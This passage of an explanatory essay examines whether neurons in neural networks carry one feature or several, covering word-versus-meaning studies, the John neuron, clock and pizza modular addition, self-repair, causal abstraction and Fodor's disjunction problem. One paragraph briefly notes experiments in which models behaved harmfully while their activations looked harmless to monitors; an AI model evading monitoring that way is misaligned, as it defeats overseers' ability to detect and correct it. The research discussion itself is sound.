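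The essay drew enthusiastic praise and some blunt criticism. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch and thinks it leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was also unconvinced.

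Hilton's objection is compatible with the audit. We could have good descriptions of 90% of a model's neurons and still be unable to explain how they work together to produce an answer. But this gap limits what we can learn about features from the audit, because whether a neuron has one job depends partly on how the rest of the model uses it.

### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes the remaining apparent polysemanticity mainly to "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron begins to respond to things related to what it already detects, then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

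Someone who saw only the first and last of these would probably call the neuron polysemantic. But "diy" connects them, because it shares letters with "iy" and a meaning with "do it yourself". The three form a chain like Armstrong's five games, where each game had something in common with the next but the first and last had nothing in common. So "iy or diy or do it yourself" doesn't describe a property that all three cases share, but the list isn't arbitrary, because each addition has a reason.

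But a chain of associations can connect almost any two things. 高 gives an example in which a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers comes to respond to other yellow things, to round things, to dogs in fields of flowers and eventually to green broccoli. We can build a similar chain for the original puzzle. A cat is like a jaguar, "Jaguar" is a make of car, and a car has a front. We can invent this chain without knowing anything about networks, so it is no evidence that any network connects cats with cars that way.

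A chain is more convincing if we can watch it form. Cammarata followed neurons during training, so we are not relying only on a story made up afterwards. If saved copies of the model show a neuron responding first to "iy", then to "diy", then to the full phrase, the order supports the explanation. A better test would be to examine a half-trained model, predict what its neurons will respond to next, and then finish the training. Even a rough success rate would help distinguish recursive generalization from free association.

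Even a well-documented chain explains only how the cases came to share a neuron. The word "mouse" came to cover a computer device because the device looked a bit like the animal, but you can't learn about the device by studying the animal. Similarly, the rest of the model may treat "iy" and "do it yourself" as one thing or separate them immediately, and we can't tell which from the order in which the neuron acquired them.

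### When the shared property is a word

Some neurons that seem to combine unrelated concepts may be detecting a word with more than one meaning. For example, a neuron that fires on text about a lender and text about a riverside has one job if it is detecting the word "bank" in both, even though it looks polysemantic.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tried to measure how common this is. They chose 407 words with at least two clearly different meanings, from sentences in which people had already labelled the meaning of each word. They then compared pairs of sentences of four kinds:

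| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" and "bank", both financial | "bank" (financial) and "bank" (of a river) |
| **Different word** | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

For each pair, they recorded the MLP neurons' activations at the chosen word and calculated how similar the two sets were. Synonyms should produce more similar activations than the two uses of "bank" if neurons respond mainly to meaning, and less similar ones if they respond mainly to the word.

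The word had the larger effect in all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In the largest, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. To compare the layers of a model, Ait Hou and Hwa used a ratio:

R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) ÷ (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

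R is positive when a shared word contributes more than a shared meaning, and it is 1 when the word accounts for all the overlap. In GPT-2, a small language model, R fell from 0.74 in the early layers to 0.29 in the late layers. In the token embeddings, the numbers that represent each piece of text before any processing, R was between 0.71 and 0.88. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the effect does not come only from these embeddings. But their GPT-2 figures also fit a simpler explanation, in which the word's identity is present in the input and matters less as the model computes the word's meaning.

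Ait Hou and Hwa found that sparse autoencoders don't remove the problem. Depending on the model and layer, 18% to 36% of the latents active for these words responded about equally to both meanings. Making the dictionary four times larger hardly changed this percentage for GPT-2, so a shortage of latents doesn't seem to cause the blending.

However, a latent that responds about equally to two meanings of a word isn't necessarily a detector of that word. One of Ait Hou and Hwa's examples did this for 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and fired on 47.5% of all inputs. They say that it encodes the form of words and not a concept, but "foot" and "church" have different forms, so it can't be detecting any one of them. It may respond to something very general about text. The 18–36% range is best read as the share of latents that respond about equally to both meanings,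 for whatever reason.

They also removed neurons by replacing their activations with an average value. Removing the neurons that responded more strongly to one meaning of a word made GPT-2 worse at predicting text with that meaning, and had little effect on text with the other. Removing the same number of neurons that responded similarly to both meanings had little effect on either kind of text. So the model distinguishes the two meanings of "bank" using other neurons, much as the sorting network needed n2 as well as n1.

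Ait Hou and Hwa argue only that researchers shouldn't count neurons that detect a word as evidence of superposition. Correcting for this removed the polysemantic label from only about 10% of the GPT-2 neurons that a standard measure had flagged. They describe the correction as conservative, but as it stands, it leaves most of the flagged neurons unexplained.

### One output for John the Ripper and a Gospel

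So far we have mostly looked for a common property in the inputs that make a neuron fire, but we can also look at what the neuron does when it fires. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, an MLP neuron in a transformer always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. If the vector is w, the neuron adds 3w when its activation is 3 and −2w when its activation is −2. Two inputs with nothing in common can therefore lead the neuron to make the same contribution.

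One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a prompt about a password-cracking tool and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper, and the Gospel is traditionally attributed to John. Shone and Dunlap found that the neuron pushes the model towards the name "John" in both cases. An automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron doesn't mention John, so a researcher who relied on it would have missed what the two prompts have in common.

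To work out what a neuron contributes, Shone and Dunlap used a method called the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed to identify the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, gives a plain account of the calculation. Researchers slightly change the residual stream at some layer and measure how the final layer changes in response. They average this over many texts and positions to get a matrix J, which converts any change at that layer into its typical effect on the final layer. The model's last step converts the final layer into a score for every possible next token, using another matrix, U. So for a neuron that adds 3w, the typical effect on the scores is:

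U × J × 3w

If "John" has by far the highest score, the neuron is adding "John". The John neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, so it always adds a negative multiple of w. Applying the J-lens to w itself would therefore show the opposite of what the neuron does.

Shone and Dunlap checked their interpretations by switching neurons off and moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a percentage of cases, not neurons, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. A neuron could add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, without ever adding both at once.

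The J-lens can also miss an effect that occurs in only a few contexts, because J is an average. And it represents effects as words, but Gurnee and colleagues argue that the concepts a model can put into words sit on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. A neuron might add "John" and also do something in that processing that no word describes. The low rate of double contributions is good evidence about what neurons add to the model's vocabulary of concepts, but weaker evidence about what else they do.

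Descriptions of this kind also work in practice. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. These results would be surprising if the descriptions fit only the original examples.

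### Grouping a neuron's firings by circuit

Each time a neuron fired in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons had caused it to fire and which later neurons used its output. They grouped firings with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that was far more important than the rest. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that circuits traced through neurons can be as sparse as those traced through SAE latents, which makes this tracing practical.

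Tigges and colleagues count two modes in one of their neurons, which responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "-ado", so the neuron might have begun with the spelling, like the neuron that started from "iy". If so, someone looking for a common property of the inputs could describe it as one detector of "-ado" words, but grouping its firings by circuit would give two jobs.

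Grouping by circuit is an improvement because it includes the effects of the neuron's firing, which distinguished the alarm network from the sorting network. But it may divide some features too finely. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads through separate pathways before joining them. If differences in the earlier neurons are enough to create a new mode, the combined dog-head neuron has two modes, even if both directions have the same effect on every later neuron. Later neurons should count for more than earlier ones when deciding whether the network uses a disjunction.

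Tigges and colleagues had an AI agent write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways. A second model, given a neuron's description, was 95% accurate at telling passages that activate the neuron from random text. Replacing the neuron's real activations with word-by-word predictions from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. New text written from the descriptions could also activate neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

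The last result is the best answer to the worry that researchers describe neurons after the fact, because the descriptions led to new cases. The 95% figure is less informative about disjunctions. If 2% of the passages that activate the Colorado neuron were about tornadoes, a description that mentioned only Colorado could still pick out the other 98% and score very well while missing the tornado passages.

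Another concern is that the descriptions work less well when a neuron fires weakly. Tigges and colleagues argue that strong activations are the ones that matter. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of the model they studied, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9%. But a small average increase could hide larger errors on rare inputs. Weak activations are also where we should expect to find unrelated features, because in superposition a neuron may contribute a little to many features.

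inneratom-ai raises a more specific problem. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that it sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which handles every token, untouched. If we include it, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, and not the 7.8% that remain in the other experts.

Sorting tokens among experts might also make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron that would respond to both dogs and cars would seem to have one job if its expert only ever received text about dogs. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from this kind of sorting. Grouping the same tokens with a simple statistical method made the neurons look almost as selective. Nobody has yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues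 used. The effect may be smaller there because the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

This is a version of a problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues reported in 2021, as Shone and Dunlap note. Explanations of a neuron can change with the dataset, so a neuron that seems to detect Colorado in news articles might seem to detect tornadoes in weather reports. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects to the work of Cammarata and of Tigges and colleagues for this reason. It suggests also trying gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and prompts that contain a new pattern for the model to learn. A description based only on ordinary text has the same weakness as "all emeralds are green or grue", because nobody has examined the cases that would distinguish the possibilities.

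Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that most of the rest have a small set of functions that a short description can cover. That description may join the functions with "or".

### Is one output enough?

Every MLP neuron adds multiples of a single vector, so in that sense every neuron, including the John neuron, does one thing. If that were enough for a neuron to have one job, no neuron could be polysemantic, and we would learn nothing about the model from the claim that a neuron has one job. The finding about the John neuron is more substantial because its vector has an effect we can name, and the name fits both prompts.

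In all of these prompts, "John" is a good word to say next. This is a real property of a text, though an unusual one. It resembles Block's example of causing sleep, a property that chemically different drugs share. If a new prompt activates the John neuron, we can predict that the model will become more likely to say "John". But we can't predict that what the model knows about passwords will also apply to the Gospels, just as we can't infer the side effects of one sleeping pill from those of another.

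So whether the neuron carries one feature depends on what uses its output. If later layers only use it to choose the next word, it doesn't matter which John the text refers to. The neuron then works like the output of the alarm network, and "a text that calls for the name John" is one feature. But later layers might also use the same vector to retrieve facts about the person or thing named. They would then have to combine it with other information to distinguish, for example, John the Ripper from the John of the Gospel.

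We could test this by adding the same amount of the neuron's vector to both prompts and comparing its effects on everything except the word "John". If it made the model more likely to mention disciples in one prompt and passwords in the other, later layers would be using it differently in each context, much as people interpret "bank" differently in different sentences. The same test would be useful for the cat and car neuron. Even if a V shape makes it fire, later layers might use that V as evidence of a pointed face in one image and of a car's bonnet in another.

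## When do many activation or weight patterns count as one feature?

With the John neuron, we know the vehicle and ask whether it carries one feature or several. Disjunctive realisation poses the opposite problem, since one content, such as "car", seems to have several vehicles. We have to ask whether the vehicles are actually different and, if so, whether they still count as one feature.

### Reordering and rescaling neurons

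Some differences between vehicles are trivial. Suppose a layer has four neurons, each with different weights. If we reorder the neurons and move each one's incoming and outgoing weights with it, the network still computes the same function. Four neurons can be ordered in 24 ways, so at least 24 settings of the weights give the same output for every input. If one of the neurons detects curves, the vehicle for "curve" is neuron 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on the order.

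We can also rescale a ReLU neuron. If we double its incoming weights and bias, its activation doubles, because ReLU(2x) = 2 × ReLU(x). Halving its outgoing weights then cancels the change. For example, an activation of 5 with an outgoing weight of 0.6 contributes 3 to a later neuron, and so does an activation of 10 with an outgoing weight of 0.3. Any positive number works in place of 2, so infinitely many weight settings compute the same function.

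These cases fail Polger and Shapiro's third condition for multiple realisation, which requires the realisers to do the same job in different ways. Reordering the neurons doesn't change how the layer works, just as using a different metal doesn't change how a waiter's corkscrew removes a cork. Rescaling changes the activation, but later neurons only receive the activation multiplied by the outgoing weight, and that product stays the same. It is like writing a length as 200 centimetres instead of 2 metres.

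Trivial differences can mislead someone who compares networks neuron by neuron. Two copies of one network could seem to have nothing in common if we shuffled the neurons in one of them. Researchers in causal representation learning face a similar problem when they try to recover the variables that produced some data. Joshi and colleagues explain that these researchers often treat two sets of recovered variables as equivalent if they differ only in order and scale.

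### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is a more serious candidate for multiple realisation. It works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 o'clock plus 3 hours is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. The trained networks usually arranged the numbers in circles, like the hours on a clock. To add two numbers, a network had to get from two points on a circle to a third, and Zhong and colleagues found what seemed to be two methods.

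In the clock method, the network adds the angles of the two points. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The sum is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. Adding angles requires multiplication, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. A transformer can multiply using attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in its input.

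In the pizza method, the network finds the midpoint of the two points, which usually lies inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock, some midpoints are:

| Numbers | Sum | Direction of midpoint from centre | Distance from centre |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 and 6 | 1 | 195° | 0.97 |
| 11 and 2 | 1 | 15° | 0.71 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | none | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | none | 0 |

The directions 15° and 195° are opposite, so all three midpoints for the sum 1 lie on one line through the centre. Each sum has its own line. The network can find the right line using absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. But the method fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line.

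With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give a weak signal. The pizza network compensated by using several circles with different spacings, so numbers far apart on one circle could be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while the clock network got every sum right.

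The two methods also predict different scores for each possible answer c. If w is the angle between consecutive numbers, then:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))  
pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum, but the pizza score shrinks as a and b get further apart on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated individual circles in the supposed pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

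If this account is right, the two methods plausibly meet all four of Polger and Shapiro's conditions. They do the same job through different kinds of computation, since the clock method adds angles and the pizza method finds midpoints, and the choice of method affects how the network reaches its answer. The difference is also more than a slight variation in accuracy, because the pizza method has a characteristic weakness that the clock method lacks.

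### Two methods, or one?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two methods have more in common than giving the right answer, because both are versions of one abstract algorithm. The paper compares this to a graph search algorithm, which programmers can implement with either a linked list or a queue.

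The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of evenly spaced numbers, and the two groups share only one number. This doesn't work directly for 59 because it is prime. McCracken and colleagues found that networks instead use looser groups, each made up of numbers that are close together on one of the network's circles. A neuron fires when the answer is in its group, and combining groups from several circles identifies the answer.

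This account makes predictions that don't follow from the definition of addition. It predicts that the number of different circles should grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of values, and McCracken and colleagues found this in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention. They also found that networks adding with 66 numbers, where exact groups are available, tended to use circles that produce those groups. Findings about one kind of network therefore carry over to the others, which is good evidence that they belong together. The description is less tidy for the later layers of deep transformers, where neurons follow more complicated patterns.

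*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from an overlapping team, makes the stronger claim that the clock method doesn't arise naturally in practice. The team downloaded the networks Zhong and colleagues had trained and studied all the neurons belonging to one circle together. In both the clock and the pizza network, the neurons' totals before the ReLU formed a flat disc, as expected if the network combined points by the pizza method. The neurons also fired most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which was supposed to be the distinguishing sign of the pizza method. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results.

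If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the best-known example of two algorithms for one task is mostly one algorithm that researchers described in two ways. But the two original networks differ in some way, even if their first layers are alike. Zhong and colleagues had measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how little the correct answer's score depended on the distance between the two numbers. The result was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

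Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did find a different arrangement in networks that receive the two numbers side by side, without adding them or passing them through attention first. These networks keep the two positions separate, which takes four coordinates and produces a torus, the surface of a doughnut:

torus: (cos wa, sin wa, cos wb, sin wb)  
disc: (cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb)

Adding the first coordinate of the torus to the third, and the second to the fourth, gives the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the two as versions of the same structure. But the torus responds about equally strongly to every pair of numbers, while the disc responds weakly to pairs that are far apart. This is a relevant difference in how the networks perform the task, so the torus and the disc may be a better example of multiple realisation than the clock and the pizza.

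### When a later layer takes over

A single network might also contain several vehicles for the same content, some of them backups. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for signs of this in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, which removed whatever that layer had contributed to the answer.

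McGrath and colleagues found that, for most attention layers, removing the layer's contribution lowered the score of the model's answer by less than the layer had added to it, even though later layers also lost a source of information. A later attention layer often contributed more, and some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. So if a layer had contributed 10 points, removing it might lower the answer's score by only 3.

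Some AI safety researchers argue that neural computations are multiply realisable. As evidence, they cite self-repair and experiments in which models behaved harmfully while their activations looked harmless to monitors. They worry that understanding a model's internal structure may therefore not be enough to predict and control its behaviour.

The 70% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it includes the MLPs' response. If we switch off a heater and the air conditioner then does less, the room will stay warmer than we expected, even though the air conditioner is not a second heater. In layer 23 of the model's 32 layers, almost all of the repair came from the MLPs.

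The attention layer that takes over is a better candidate for a second vehicle. But McGrath and colleagues point out that it might replace the missing features or only make up for the effect of their loss on the final score, and their experiment doesn't distinguish the two. Even if the layer does replace the features, it might do so in the same way as the original, which would make it a backup of the same kind rather than a different kind of vehicle.

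Either way, self-repair means we can't conclude that a part of a network was doing little just because removing it has little effect, since something else may have compensated.

### Which states can we swap?

Causal abstraction gives a formal way to decide which internal states belong together. It compares a network with a simpler algorithm that is supposed to explain it. A mapping, τ, assigns each state of some part of the network to a value of a variable in the algorithm. As Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define it, every value must have at least one state. It will usually have many. If h is a state and v is a value, then the states that realise v are:

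τ⁻¹(v) = {h : τ(h) = v}

This set is a disjunction, since the variable has the value v exactly when the network is in this state or that state or any other state in the set.

The mapping also has to get the effects right. Let N(x, h) be the network's output when we give it input x but force the chosen part into state h. Let A(x, v) be the algorithm's output when we give it the same input but force the variable to have the value v. For a single variable, the main requirement is:

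N(x, h) = A(x, τ(h)) for every x and h that we test

Two states with the same value v therefore both lead to the output A(x, v), so swapping them does not change the output for any input x.

For example, suppose that every image contains at most one dog. Neuron 1 is active for a dog facing left and neuron 2 for a dog facing right, so the two neurons are in state (1, 0) or (0, 1) when there is a dog. Let c be 1 if there is a ball at the right-hand edge of the image and 0 otherwise. Now consider two networks with these same neurons. A "play" network detects a dog and a ball in the same image, and a "gaze" network detects a dog facing the ball:

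play = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + c − 1)  
gaze = ReLU(h₂ + c − 1)

| State (h₁, h₂) | Ball (c) | Play output | Gaze output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the play network, swapping (1, 0) and (0, 1) never changes the output, so both states can count as the single value "dog". In the gaze network, swapping them changes the output when there is a ball, so treating them as one value would be a mistake, even though the neurons and their states are the same as in the play network.

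Someone who tested the gaze network only on images without a ball would miss this, because both states would always give 0. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point with two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but bringing a magnet near them will. They recommend that researchers say which interventions they used and which explanations they could not distinguish with them.

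The requirement determines which groupings are allowed, but not which of them to choose. We could also explain the play network with an algorithm whose variable has separate values for left-facing and right-facing dogs, and which then treats those values the same way. That algorithm would also pass every test.

### When any algorithm fits

Causal abstraction has a more serious problem if we allow any mapping at all. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies mappings that convert a layer's activations into new coordinates and then assign some of these coordinates to each variable in the algorithm. The conversion has to be reversible, so that researchers can change a coordinate and convert the result back into activations. The paper proves, under five assumptions, that if the conversion can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task will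 fit any network that performs the task.

The most important assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer. The activations therefore identify the input, and a sufficiently complicated mapping can assign them whatever value the algorithm needs at that point. Another assumption is that, for each possible output, every layer has some state that leads to it, which lets the mapping produce the right answer after an intervention. Sutter and colleagues describe the result as an extreme form of overfitting.

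They also found such mappings in practice. They gave language models prompts like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the repeated name was the first or second of the pair. To test a mapping, they copied this variable's coordinates from the model's processing of one prompt into its processing of another and checked whether the model's answer changed as the algorithm predicted.

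Complicated mappings passed this test 100% of the time, even in untrained models with random weights, where the mapping must have performed the computation itself. Simple linear mappings, which only take weighted sums of activations, did much better after the model was trained, and their performance rose roughly with the model's own ability.

The complicated mappings did badly when Sutter and colleagues trained them on one set of names and tested them on another. We should expect this from a "grue"-like grouping, which fits every case so far but doesn't help predict new ones. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a useful check, although the theorem guarantees that some mapping fits those inputs too.

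### 45,543 readings of a tiny network

Even a network that computes a simple function can have too many explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR (exclusive "or"). It was small enough for them to check every circuit, or subnetwork.

They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logical operations such as "and" and "or" by deciding which activations of each neuron counted as 0 and which as 1. Each circuit had about 536 acceptable interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

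The neuron ReLU(a + b), which can be 0, 1 or 2, shows how this can happen. It computes "or" if we count both 1 and 2 as "true", but "and" if we count only 2. Later neurons rule out some interpretations, because the whole series of operations has to give the right answer, but in this network hundreds of interpretations remained for a typical circuit.

Méloux and colleagues also started from the other direction, by choosing an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tried two ways of computing XOR:

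(A or B) and not (A and B)  
(A and not B) or (B and not A)

In total, 159 mappings passed every intervention test, including some for each algorithm. The two algorithms give the same answers through different intermediate steps, so we can't tell from these tests which one the network uses.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logical operations at once reduced the number, at least up to four operations. This gives some hope for large models, which have to do many things with the same neurons. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

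The count of 45,543 circuits is high partly because the standard was lenient. A circuit counted as valid if it computed XOR with the rest of the network removed, which doesn't show that the full network relies on it. But the 159 mappings passed intervention tests on the full network, so a stricter standard for circuits would not solve the whole problem.

### Natural mappings

Lewis faced a similar problem with properties. There are so many that sharing one doesn't explain why two things resemble each other, unless some properties are more natural than others. Likewise, if any set of activation patterns can realise a value, we learn little by showing that a network realises an algorithm. Researchers therefore need to treat some mappings between patterns and values as special, and they usually choose linear ones.

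One reason for this choice is how the network itself computes. The next layer starts by computing weighted sums of the activations, so it can directly use information that a weighted sum picks out. A lookup table based on serial numbers may pick out something that no later neuron could use.

But being linear is neither necessary nor sufficient for being natural. Networks may store some information in ways that no weighted sum captures, as with Hewitt's steering vector, whose effect depended on its size. We would miss such cases if we considered only linear mappings. We would also still admit "cat + car", which is a weighted sum but also the kind of mixture that a notion of naturalness was meant to exclude.

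Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear mappings, we assume an answer to how networks represent things, but if we allow all mappings, the test becomes trivial. They suggest deciding case by case and weighing a mapping's accuracy against its complexity. This is like Lewis's view that naturalness comes in degrees, but it leaves open how much complexity is too much. Lewis could also take naturalness as basic, but an interpretability researcher who took a mapping's naturalness as basic could not settle a disagreement with someone who preferred another mapping.

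### Comparing networks without interpreting them

It may be easier to tell whether two networks work the same way than to say how either works. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) start from the principle that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. We can't list every such network, so they generate a sample by altering parts of a model that don't affect how it does the task.

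They then take two variants of one model and one variant of another, and measure how well a linear transformation can convert one variant's activations into another's. If the two models work differently, variants of the same model should be more alike. If the models work the same way, variants of the same model should be more alike only about half the time. Sun and Toneva turn this into a score, which is 0 if variants of the same model are always more alike and 1 if they are more alike half the time. Reordering and rescaling neurons are linear transformations, so these trivial differences should not affect the score.

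To test the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. The researchers made 100 networks for each algorithm. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. So the method could separate the six algorithms and show that some were more alike than others.

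They also compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the task of working out who received something, as in the sentence about the mango. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that the families use different circuits for this task. If results like these hold up, researchers could study a small model and apply their findings to a larger one when the score between the two is high.

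But the earlier difficulties still apply to this method. It measures similarity using linear transformations, so it could miss a similarity that only a more complicated transformation would reveal. It also requires researchers to know which parts of a model don't matter, and Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that there may be many equally good ways to decide that.

Similar questions arise when we compare networks with people. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, argue that deep learning has given philosophers their most plausible examples so far of human abilities realised in something other than a brain. (This McGrath, a philosopher, did not work on *The Hydra Effect*.) Some critics of multiple realisation argue that creatures with the same mental state also share a brain state, if we define brain states partly by what they do. McGrath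 and Russin point out that to include artificial networks, we would have to define brain states entirely by what they do, which would make brain states themselves multiply realised.

They also reject the common inference that, because the mind is multiply realisable, we can study it without studying what realises it. Suppose you are trying to work out the rules of chess by watching people play. You could play chess with coconuts, so a pawn's shape is not part of what makes it a pawn. But if the eight pieces in the front row all look the same, that is a good clue that they all move the same way. Similarly, the neurons that carry a feature in one network can help us work out what the feature is, even if another network carries it quite differently.

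## Does a feature that fires on the wrong input make an error or mean "this or that"?

We need to know what gives a vehicle its content before we can say that two vehicles carry the same content. The simplest answer, that a unit represents whatever makes it fire, would mean that a unit can never misrepresent its input.

### Horses, and cows on dark nights

Suppose a certain state occurs in your brain when you see a horse. One dark night you see a cow, take it for a horse, and the same state occurs. Intuitively, the state means "horse" and you have made a mistake. But if a state means whatever causes it, this one means "horse or cow on a dark night", and it is correct because you are looking at a cow on a dark night. The same reasoning would turn any other mistake into a correct representation of something disjunctive.

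Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, and in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) he traced it to theories that base content on correlation. If the state occurs 100 times, 95 because of horses and five because of cows on dark nights, "horse" fits 95 cases and "horse or cow on a dark night" fits all 100. A theory that assigns the content with the best correlation will therefore assign the disjunction. Fodor proposed his own solution in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and *A Theory of Content* (1990).

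Researchers who label a unit by looking at what activates it face the same problem. If a unit fires on horses and on one dark photograph of a cow, firing on the cow is an error under the label "horse" and correct under the label "horse or dark cow", even though the list of activating images is the same in both cases.

### Dretske's learning period

Fred Dretske proposed in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) that only what happens during learning fixes the content of a state. A teacher makes sure the learner comes to enter the state in response to horses. After the lessons end, the state means "horse", and it is an error if a cow triggers it.

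Fodor objected that learning has no clear end, since people keep adjusting how they use a concept. The proposal also can't explain errors in innate states, which aren't learned. But his main objection is that a cow wandering past in the dark during the lessons would have set off the state too. So the lessons connected the state with "horse or cow on a dark night", even though no cow happened to appear.

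Dretske can't dismiss this as hypothetical, because his theory depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. Cohen's *Information and Content* gives the example of a thermometer in one of two rooms that happen to be equally warm. The thermometer carries information only about its own room, because its reading would change if that room got colder but not if the other one did.

Dretske could reply that the teacher would have corrected the student for responding to the cow. Fodor rejected this reply because it makes content depend on what the teacher intends. The theory was supposed to explain how a physical state can be about anything, so it can't rely on intentions, which are already about something.

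### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution is that errors depend on correct uses, and not the other way round. Cows on dark nights cause the "horse" state only because horses do. If horses stopped causing it, cows would stop too, but if you learned to recognise cows in the dark, horses would still cause it. The state therefore means "horse".

The dependence has to hold now, regardless of how the responses were learned. Salivating doesn't mean "food", even though the dogs in Pavlov's experiments salivated at a bell only because they had first salivated at food.

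The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes several objections to the theory. One is that it may assume what it sets out to explain. The natural explanation for why cows trigger the state only because horses do is that we mistake cows for horses, which presupposes that the state already means "horse". Another is that an electrode in the brain might trigger the state whether or not horses could.

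A third objection is that the theory implies the brain state means an image on the retina, not a horse. In a simplified case, every horse produces the same retinal image, and that image causes the state. If horses changed their appearance, they would stop causing the state, but the old image would still cause it. The link with the image is therefore more basic than the link with horses, and the theory assigns meaning by the more basic link.

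The theory also has trouble with things we can't tell apart, such as jadeite and nephrite, the two minerals called jade, before chemists could distinguish them. Anything that stopped one from causing the thought "jade" would have stopped the other too, so neither causal link depends on the other in the one-sided way the theory requires.

### What the state is for

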